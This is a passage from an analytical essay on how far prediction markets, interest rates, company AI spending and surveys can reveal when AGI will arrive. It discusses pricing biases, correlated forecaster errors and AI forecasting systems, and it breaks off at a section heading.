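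She might expect this because everyone will be richer. The 35 people who answered on Metaculus expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. She might also think there is a 50% chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe in which nobody can collect their winnings. A contract that pays only if humanity dies out would be worthless to every buyer, even one who thought extinction was likely.

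Scored forecasts have this problem too. Metaculus users give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but if that happens, the forecasters who answered 1% won't be alive to see their bad scores.

Other people may need money more after AGI. Metaculus forecasters expect about 40% of the US population to have a job five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years, though only 28 of them answered this question. A programmer who fears losing her salary might value a dollar after AGI twice as much as a dollar now. If she put the same 40% probability on YES, she would pay up to 56 cents for it as insurance, as much as someone who put the probability at 80% and had no such fear.

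### Few traders and small profits

Prices also differ from probabilities because traders earn too little by correcting them. By June 2026, 504 people had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, according to Struct. Only $9,139 was available to trade against. A contract on which company would be the world's largest at the end of June had attracted $3.15 million.

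Suppose "yes" costs 11 cents, the lowest price The Information reported, with a year to run, and a trader thinks the true chance is 5%. She can buy "no" for 89 cents and expects to get back 95 cents, a return of 6.7%, while a savings account pays 4%. If she could stake the whole $9,139 at that price, she would earn about $250 for her research beyond what the savings account pays. A wealthy manipulator could also move the price in such a market cheaply.

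Caution further reduces a trader's incentive to correct the price. Suppose YES on a nine-year contract costs 35 cents and a trader thinks the probability is 40%. Under the Kelly rule, she would stake about 8% of her money, which would raise the typical growth of her wealth by about half a percent over the nine years. The same money in the bank would earn her more than 3% of her wealth with no risk, so she has no financial reason to correct the five-point error.

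Fees matter little on the Polymarket contract, where traders had paid $71 in total. They matter more when the profit is tiny. A one-cent fee would take half the gain from the contradiction between the 2039 and 2040 prices.

### Evidence from contracts that have settled

Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's 2013 paper *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* presents a model in which long waits push prices towards the middle, so that contracts on unlikely events become overpriced and those on likely events underpriced. They found this pattern in a large set of real trades, where prices were fairly well calibrated when little time remained and significantly biased when the event was further off. They also found that only traders content with a low return on their money could have profited from the error, as the arithmetic above implies.

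Le's study and the Princeton thesis on Polymarket, both more recent, point in the same direction.

Interest alone can't explain these errors. A month's wait at 4% accounts for an error of about a third of a cent, but Kalshi's political prices were off by far more. Some traders may demand returns far higher than 4%, and others may be cautious or poorly informed. Whatever the cause, it would probably also affect the price of a nine-year contract, in addition to interest. These studies mostly cover contracts that ran for weeks or months, so nobody knows how large the combined error would be.

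### Contracts designed for long waits

The simplest remedy is for the exchange to pay interest on the money it holds. If it pays the rate that traders could earn elsewhere, waiting costs them nothing and the 30-cent gap disappears. But a trader who expects 8% a year from shares still has a reason to stay away. For that trader, the gap would be 50 cents without interest and still about 37 cents with 4% interest.

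Interest also doesn't correct for a change in the value of money after AGI. Suppose a buyer thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline and expects money to be worth half as much afterward. On average, a dollar saved until the deadline will be worth 80 cents to her, and a YES share will be worth 20 cents. She will therefore pay at most 25 cents for YES, even if she earns full interest on it.

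Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since 2024, but its AGI prices still look odd. Taken as probabilities, the June prices for whether any company will claim AGI imply a chance of about a third each year until the end of 2028, then 19% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. Traders may think that a company that hasn't claimed AGI by 2030 will no longer be interested in using the term. The later contracts may also have too few traders to correct their prices.

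Barnett and Besiroglu proposed another remedy, a series of two-year contracts running until the final deadline. In one version, each contract pays if AGI arrives within its own two years. A trader who sees a 40% chance of AGI over nine years, with the same chance every year, would then give each contract about an 11% chance of paying. Nobody would correct a YES price between 10 and 17 cents, and over nine years those prices imply anything from 38% to 58%. That is barely better than a single contract that pays YES holders as soon as AGI arrives, because a sceptic who keeps renewing still has money tied up for the whole nine years.

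Each contract could instead pay according to what Metaculus forecasters think after two years. A trader who expects their forecast to be 40% would then buy below 37 cents and bet against the contract above 45 cents. The price would be much more informative, but she would profit from predicting Metaculus forecasters rather than AI, and could lose money if she were right about AI before they were.

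A third design gives the money first to the person who expects catastrophe. In a separate bet about the end of the world, Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky will pay him back with a profit if the world survives until 2030. This lets Yudkowsky use the money while it is still worth something. Commenters on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer recommended this structure.

Suppose a sceptic pays a believer $100 now and receives $200 in nine years if there has been no catastrophe. With interest at 4%, the believer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is above 29%, and the sceptic gains if it is below that. The believer is in effect borrowing at 8% a year and repaying only if there is no catastrophe. One commenter asked why she wouldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. If a bank would lend to her at 6%, she would owe $169 instead of $200, so she would take the bank loan first. Someone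 who needed cash and didn't fear AI might also accept the sceptic's offer, so accepting it doesn't prove that a person expects a catastrophe.

The same arrangement works for bets on AGI that don't involve a catastrophe. The sceptic pays the believer 42 cents now, and the believer pays back $1 in nine years if AGI hasn't arrived. No money changes hands after AGI, so its value in that world doesn't matter. The implied probability can also be calculated exactly from the price. If a guaranteed dollar in nine years costs 70 cents today, a price of 42 cents implies a 60% chance of no AGI (42/70).

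But the sceptic has to trust the believer to have a dollar in nine years and to pay it. To guarantee payment, an exchange would make the believer deposit the full dollar at the start. She would receive 42 cents and lock up a dollar, which is the same as buying YES for 58 cents.

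## What do interest rates and investment say about AI timelines?

AGI contracts attract little money, but investors in ordinary financial markets stake far more on the distant future. Someone who buys a 30-year government bond gains or loses depending on how rich people are in 30 years, and a company that builds a data centre is betting that it can sell what the machines produce. Neither names a date for AGI, so economists have to infer one from what they pay.

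### How an interest rate contains a forecast

The real interest rate is what savers earn after inflation. In the standard economic model, it depends on three things:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, the yearly return people would want for waiting even if nothing else changed. δ is the yearly risk of human extinction, and g is the yearly growth in what people consume. γ, the curvature term, measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

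With 1% impatience, a utility curvature of 1, 2% growth and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3%. If people came to expect 10% growth, it would be 11%, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. A yearly extinction risk of 1% adds one percentage point to either rate, because people also save less if they may not live to spend the money.

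Hopes and fears about AI therefore both push up the real interest rate. Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth may raise profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them, and extinction would make every share worthless. Fear of AI can also raise the price of AI shares. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) presents a model, built by AI agents from his outline, in which a breakthrough raises total output by half but cuts the typical investor's consumption by a quarter. Investors buy AI shares as insurance, and a 1% chance of the breakthrough is enough to make the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly double that of other shares.

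### The case against short timelines

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning to AI timelines in *AGI and the EMH*. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.) They concluded from low long-term real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. They defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or drives humanity extinct. With 1% impatience and a curvature of 1, expected growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

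Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tests whether real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. Earlier researchers had to estimate expected inflation. To avoid this, they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show the real rate directly. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The three also used professional forecasts for 89 countries, and found that when forecasters raised their expectations of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average.

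That is half the response in the worked example, but a jump to 30% growth would still add about 15 percentage points to the interest rate. But the evidence comes from much smaller changes. The researchers dropped cases in which growth forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys, and changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates.

For extinction risk, Chow and colleagues cite less direct evidence, from studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

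Interest rates have risen since 2022. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the US at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He still thinks investors do not expect explosive growth soon, though he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5% growth rather than 2% or 3%.

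### How much a low rate rules out

The formula can mislead when investors are unsure about AI. Suppose impatience and curvature are as before, and investors expect growth of 2% a year for 20 years, then some chance of a jump to 30% for ten years. A bond pays the same dollar either way, but after those ten years people would be 11 times richer than without the jump, so the dollar would be worth very little to them. Almost all of the bond's value today therefore comes from the possibility that growth stays at 2%.

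| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

If investors were certain of explosive growth within 30 years, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. But a 50% chance adds only about two percentage points, and a 20% chance adds less than one. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by more than that, three to four points, since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Interest rates can therefore show that investors as a group are not confident of such growth, but we can't use them to tell whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%.

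The rate also depends on what investors think AI will do to the economy, not only on when they expect AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 but thinks it will take decades to raise growth would be happy to buy a 30-year bond at 2.75%.

### Who sets the rate, and who gains from AI

People who expect explosive growth may own too little of the money in the bond market to move prices much. They could bet against long-term bonds, but would profit only if other investors came to agree with them while money still mattered. Otherwise their best response is to borrow and spend now, and few households can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's rate. Chow and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter if ordinary savers ignore AI as long as professional investors take it into account. But that assumes these investors have thought about AI and are willing to back their views for decades.

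Another objection is that AI's gains may go to a few people. The formula uses growth in bond buyers' consumption, so if the economy grows by 10% a year while their consumption shrinks by 1%, the rate is 1% − 1% = 0%. The economist Caleb Maresca has built a similar model, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints his summary. In it, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, and the rate on safe investments falls to nearly zero. Maresca (2025) reached the opposite result with a different model, in which people race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

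Growth may bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI produced treatments that added decades to people's lives, money might be worth more to them after AGI, which would give them a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks the objection weakens the argument without refuting it, because new goods have so far slowed, but not stopped, the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer.

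Interest rates can also rise because of AI even if no one expects AGI. Halperin thinks that borrowing to build data centres, such as Meta's bond of about $27 billion, is probably already pushing rates up.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

If long-term interest rates reflect expectations about AI, they should move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* using yields, the interest rates that US government bonds pay at their current prices. Their July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the standard model, yields would have risen if better AI had made investors expect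 faster growth.

To test whether the falls in yields could be due to chance, the researchers drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields changed around them. Falls as large as the real ones were rare within 15 trading days of the random dates (p = .039, adjusted for the number of bonds tested). Within 30 trading days, the result was not significant (p = .132).

They then used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that moved it earlier (p = .007 for the shorter window). Investors therefore seem to have reacted to AI, or to something that tended to happen at the same time. For example, one double release came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date made little difference,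 but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

The size of the falls is hard to explain. To produce them in the standard model, each release would have had to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. If extreme outcomes were the whole explanation, the 30 releases would have cut that yearly chance by 2.9 points, so it must have started at 2.9% or more. A yearly chance of 2.9% amounts to about an even chance within 25 years. Investors who believed this would have demanded a much higher rate than the 1.6% real yield on ten-year US bonds at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and discuss several other explanations.

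One explanation for falling yields is that AI makes the government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Lustig, Kung and Paron note that tax revenue rises much more than government spending when the economy grows faster. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and, if investors fully took this into account, lower yields by about 0.7 points. Falling yields could then mean that investors expect more from AI. However, Congress might give away the extra revenue in tax cuts. Andrews and Farboodi also find that the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around AI releases, which counts against this explanation.

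*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the asset manager PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors want for the risk of holding long-term bonds. That half would then reflect how investors feel about risk, not what interest rates they expect in future.

The pattern also depends on which models the researchers count. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly moved on average. Metaculus's dates for AGI shifted similarly around both kinds, even though yields moved in opposite directions. He also found no clear difference in yield movements between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and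 those that moved it later, which conflicts with the main result of the July update. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar when they add releases from Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open-weight models.

Low interest rates are weak evidence that AGI is far off, because economists don't yet agree on whether good news about AI raises or lowers yields. If Lustig and his co-authors are right, investors could respond to shorter timelines by accepting lower yields.

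### Company spending as a bet

Technology companies are betting on AI much more directly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware puts their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI. For comparison, Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

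They treat this spending as an implicit forecast by people with money at risk. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, which concludes that the companies' spending and the industry's forecasts imply high expected growth, though with great uncertainty. Bond yields and company budgets therefore seem to imply different forecasts.

But a company can spend heavily on AI without thinking that AGI is likely. Suppose a $100 billion data centre will earn $60 billion if AI remains an ordinary business and $500 billion if it transforms the economy. Building it is worthwhile if the chance of a transformation is above about 9%. If a company that didn't build would also lose $200 billion of its existing business to rivals in a transformation, the threshold falls to about 6%. So the more business a company fears losing to rivals, the less we can infer from its spending about how likely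 it thinks AGI is.

Sarma and colleagues caution that companies may invest because falling behind would be catastrophic, rather than because they have concluded that AGI is near. They add that the largest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. A company that has told investors to expect AGI soon needs to spend as if it believed this, and can then point to the spending as proof. These companies also have few comparably attractive uses for so much money.

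We can't infer a date for transformative AI from spending on data centres either, because data centres can earn money from ordinary AI services, as they already do for OpenAI and Anthropic. Halperin thinks the next few years could resemble the late 1990s, with a surge in economic growth and large profits for AI companies, but nothing close to 30% growth.

### Large markets and small ones

The table compares these signals with the Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027.

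| Signal | Money involved | What it measures | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields on US government bonds | About $32 trillion of debt | Expected growth and extinction risk over the life of the bond | Monetary policy, saving, government finances |
| Investment by four technology companies | Up to about $740 billion in 2026 | Expected profits from AI | Fear of rivals, lack of other uses for the money |
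| Polymarket contract on OpenAI | $78,000 traded by June 2026 | The chance of an announcement by a set date | Wording, few traders |

Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies may want to move prices in small markets to influence public beliefs about timelines. The bond market is too large for anyone to do that, but larger markets also give less specific evidence about timelines. A half-point change in bond yields could have a dozen causes, whereas the Polymarket price is for a question about one company and one date.

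Prediction markets and interest rates can also differ without contradicting each other. Kalshi's price for a company claiming AGI before 2029 was 64% in June 2026, and the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% in March 2026. Both could be right, because a company can announce AGI without making the economy grow faster.

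## Do shared backgrounds and shared beliefs distort the average forecast?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive come from a much narrower group than the investors who set bond yields. People rarely join a forecasting survey or trade an AGI contract unless AI already interests them, and those who do may hold similar views and read the same things. If the group leans towards early dates, its average will be too early however many members answer. A group with no such lean can still be wrong on a particular question if its members make the same mistake, because averaging doesn't cancel a shared error.

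### Who makes the forecasts

AI Digest found the 421 participants in its 2025 survey mainly through X and its monthly newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave a more than 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In the 2023 survey, which used the same definition, published AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Surveying more newsletter readers would not close this 17-year gap.

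The organisers of the 2023 survey chose whom to ask from lists of published authors, so it did not rely on volunteers in the same way. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But nobody can calculate a response rate for people with long timelines, since those who didn't reply never gave a forecast.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that the most optimistic tend to work on AGI. In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median other AI researcher, and AI researchers expected it sooner than other people did. Of the 41 predictions made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. AI Impacts concluded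 that published dates were probably too early by something like decades.

These samples were small, and the same pattern would appear if AGI researchers knew more. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* lists expertise as a possible explanation, along with selection and people's usual optimism about their own projects. The 2022 tournament provides some support for expertise, since experts there underestimated AI by less than superforecasters did. But that result concerns the next few years, and the AGI researchers were predicting something much further off.

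People who expect AI soon are more likely to say so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The ten expected dates average 2050, but the five published dates average 2025. Surveys avoid this problem because they put the question to everyone.

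Prediction markets attract a different crowd. Verasight polled 1,000 American adults in March and found that nearly nine in ten had never traded on an event-contract platform (*Nearly nine in ten have never traded on event-contract platforms*, 2026). CBS News' *Prediction markets offer the lure of fast money* reports that about three million of Kalshi's four million active users are men and that six in ten users are aged 18 to 34.

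Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks. The median account made 46 trades, and the average trade was worth $6.50. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up nearly all the trading volume on the site. Pew picked the accounts from recent trades on ten popular events, which favours frequent traders, so the typical user may trade even less.

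This doesn't show that traders misjudge AI. Young men would distort the price of an AGI contract only if their views on AI differed from other people's, and no one seems to have surveyed the few people who trade these contracts. Sports bettors are unlikely to correct any distortion, since the median Polymarket user places about three-quarters of their trades on a single topic.

Metaculus has more skilled members. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) calls them an elite population because their combined forecasts on 568 settled questions had a Brier score of 0.084, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. But those questions covered many subjects, and some of the site's questions about AGI have been answered by fewer than 40 people.

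People who offer public wagers are the smallest group. Barnett took part in three of the five bets described earlier, and most of the other participants were academics or members of forums that debate AI. Their record is better evidence about these few people than about bettors in general.

### When an unusual group still forecasts well

Unusual views about AGI don't always make short-term forecasts less accurate. AI Digest participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. But 90% of participants expected HLMI by 2040, so about four in five of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The comparison was therefore mostly between short timelines and slightly longer ones, and few participants shared the median researcher's timeline.

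People's dates for AGI also depend on how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI will take decades. A group that trusts benchmarks too much could therefore predict every benchmark correctly and still expect AGI too early.

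In theory, a market corrects such a bias, because anyone who disagrees can profit by betting against it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that prices were too optimistic in online markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. Most of the purchases by other traders came from strangers, who had no obvious reason to flatter anyone. Their first-day trades moved the price only about half as far towards the eventual outcome as trades did in markets on outside events. The person with the goal had the information that would have corrected the price.

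A contract on whether an AI company will meet its own target is similar, since the company knows the most about its chances. But rivals, investors and journalists watch the company, so traders may have more information in this case.

### How many independent forecasts is a crowd worth?

Suppose 421 people each guess the year AGI will arrive and are typically off by ten years. If their errors are independent, early and late guesses mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by about six months (10 divided by the square root of 421). Averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that people share when their errors are correlated.

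Survey statisticians have a formula for how much this matters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation between two people's errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The result is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise. This assumes everyone is equally skilled and every pair is equally correlated.

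For 421 people and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 420 × 0.3 = 127, so the crowd is equivalent to about 3.3 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, it is equivalent to about 10. A larger crowd would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. The last two columns of the table show the average forecast's typical error in the example, first for a group with no lean and then for one that tends to guess five years too early.

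| Correlation (r) | Worth of 10 people | Worth of 421 people | Most that any crowd is worth | Typical error of 421 people, no lean | Typical error, five-year lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 421 | No limit | 0.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10 | 3.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 years | 7.4 years |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 years | 9.8 years |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general case, in which sources can differ in accuracy and in how closely they are related. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be remarkably low.

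Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. If that range applied to the AI Digest participants, all 421 would be equivalent to between three and ten independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, and the usual method won't work because it requires many settled questions. The equivalent number is even lower when some forecasters have more influence than others. For example, if one trader has most of the money in a market, the price can reflect little more than that trader's opinion.

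Bias and correlated errors have reduced the benefit of averaging forecasts in other fields. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) studied the COVID-19 forecasts that US health officials collected from many research teams between 2020 and 2022. Averaging the models improved accuracy by 34%, but it would have improved accuracy by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. Fourteen of the models were in one cluster, with an average correlation of 0.86, so by the formula they were worth only about 1.1 independent models.

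Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found something similar among professional economic forecasters. The average forecast was only moderately better than the individual ones, whereas the averages of simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members almost every time. Disagreement doesn't guarantee an accurate average, since the real crowd's error tended to be larger when its members disagreed more, perhaps because people disagree most about the hardest questions.

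But correlation between forecasters is a poor reason to trust one favourite expert over the crowd. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed mathematically that a weighted average is almost always a better choice than the single best member, even when members are biased. The exception is when one can identify that member with certainty, which nobody can do for AGI.

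### Where shared errors come from

Forecasters often rely on the same few sources. Someone who reads a respected report and adopts its date gives that report more weight in the average without adding new information. The LEAP panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public have very different backgrounds, but their median forecasts of AI's time horizon were almost the same, and all three were too low. They had all seen the same starting figure and could look up the same trend.

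*Majority rules*, a review of research on how people weigh other people's opinions, finds that people consistently fail to allow for correlation between those opinions, even when an experimenter tells them how strong it is. Readers may therefore find ten forecasters with shared backgrounds or beliefs who all say 2030 much more convincing than they should.

People's predictions also become more correlated when they can see what others predicted, according to Davis-Stober and colleagues, and this can make the crowd less accurate. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that exchanging estimates helped groups in some studies and led to herding in others.

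The AI Digest survey showed participants a starting value for each question, and some of those values were out of date. The revenue figure was several months old, so everyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate started from a number that was 27% too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some participants based their forecasts on a best score of 55% after OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 72%, probably because the survey updated its figure several weeks late.

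A single surprise can also affect the answers to many questions at once. When o3 was announced, it raised the best reported scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. It was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and forecasters who had not expected such models to work so well were wrong about both benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability.

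Correlated outcomes also make a track record less informative, and the effective-number formula can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of a hundred AI questions, and the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.1. Those hundred questions are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. The share that comes true will typically differ from 70% by about 15 percentage points by chance, compared with 5 if the questions were independent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily look badly calibrated after a hundred questions, and a poorly calibrated one could look perfect by luck.

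### AI systems that forecast and trade

AI systems now make their own forecasts and bets. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that the founder of one start-up told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. Systems like his make some prices more accurate, but if many of them make the same mistakes, adding more won't add independent opinions.

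Spiro asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the 568 settled Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was almost the same after he excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

Some of that correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who independently give an event a 60% chance will both be off by 0.4 if it happens and by 0.6 if it doesn't. A high correlation can therefore come from events that were hard to predict as well as from biases the models share. But all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a shared bias.

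Newer models are also closely related. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 Metaculus questions to test four leading models and one they had trained themselves. The best combination of five forecasts used four different models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out reduced the combination's accuracy most, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference.

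*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated markets whose traders were copies of one model. The errors of ten copies had a correlation of 0.70, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, and going from five traders to forty did not help. Mixing two different models raised the equivalent number of independent traders to about 2.3.

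They traced much of the correlation to a training step in which developers teach a model to prefer answers that people rate highly. In one family of models, that step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. However, the models were small and the questions tested common misconceptions rather than future events, so the exact figures may not apply to the AI systems that trade on Kalshi.

Agreement between AI forecasters can be misleading because they may make the same errors. Alexander asked two commercial AI systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Her agreement is more reassuring because her errors are less likely to match theirs.

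AI forecasts can also look independent of the market while mostly repeating it. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, takes half of its questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and shows entrants the current price or crowd forecast. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system had ranked above the superforecasters on these questions for the first time.

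In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared entrants' forecasts with the market price. Of the 527 entrants with enough settled questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after he corrected for multiple tests. The comparison was slightly unfair to entrants because it used a price ten days newer than the one they had seen. When the older price was the benchmark, 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard still did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

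The institute had also run its own models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. For one of the top 30 entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market.

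The superforecasters had also seen the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their median scored 4.7 points higher than copying the price would have, so they probably added something, but it is not independent of the market price.

An AI system that only repeats the market price has no reason to trade, so it does little harm. Many systems that use the same model could do more damage if they all judged the same price wrong and bet in the same direction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading research, describes conflicting evidence on such herding. In Federal Reserve experiments, AI agents copied one another less than people did, but another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in their instructions. Nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

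Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy AI. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but not significantly more than the actual outcomes would explain (p = .36). This is weak evidence about how people forecast now, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and its second measurement was from early 2023, when AI models were much worse forecasters.

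### What would make forecasts more independent

Organisers could collect each person's forecast before showing them a market price or anyone else's answer, then let them revise it. The first forecasts would show how much people disagree on their own, and the revised ones would include what they learned from one another. Organisers could also ask people where their number came from, and count fifty people who took their date from the same report as one source.

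Averaging each group separately before combining them would also help. Suppose 400 readers of an AI newsletter and 20 economists forecast the same question, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3. A plain average gives the economists less than 5% of the weight. By the formula, the readers count as 3.3 independent forecasters and the economists as 3.0, so the two groups should get nearly equal weight if they are equally skilled and one group's errors are unrelated to the other's.

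Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgements differ most from everyone else's, and that a less skilled person can improve the average more than a more skilled one. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* recommends combining intuitive and analytical judgements, and predicts a greater benefit in large crowds. For AI traders, Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number and consider requiring traders to disclose which model they use.

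Extremizing, which moves the average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, needs more care in a crowd with shared backgrounds and beliefs, because it works best when each person knows something the others don't. If everyone has read the same reports, it mostly makes the shared opinion sound more certain.

Even people who never read one another's work would share some errors about AGI. They all have to guess whether present methods will keep improving or hit a limit, and many of them will be wrong in the same direction. A margin of error calculated from the number of respondents doesn't account for these shared errors. For the 421 people in the example, that margin would be six months, but the average could easily be off by five years or more.

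## How much weight should policymakers give to market-implied timelines?

Officials have to decide now on safety testing, research budgets and help for workers, some of which take years to set up, before any forecaster has a record on AGI. The available forecasts are also far apart. In mid-2026 Metaculus's median for general AI was 2030, while the LEAP experts, who used a broader definition, gave 2050. Market prices deserve real weight on questions that have clear criteria and settle within months, but very little on the date of AGI. For many decisions, the exact date makes no difference.

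### What forecasts are for

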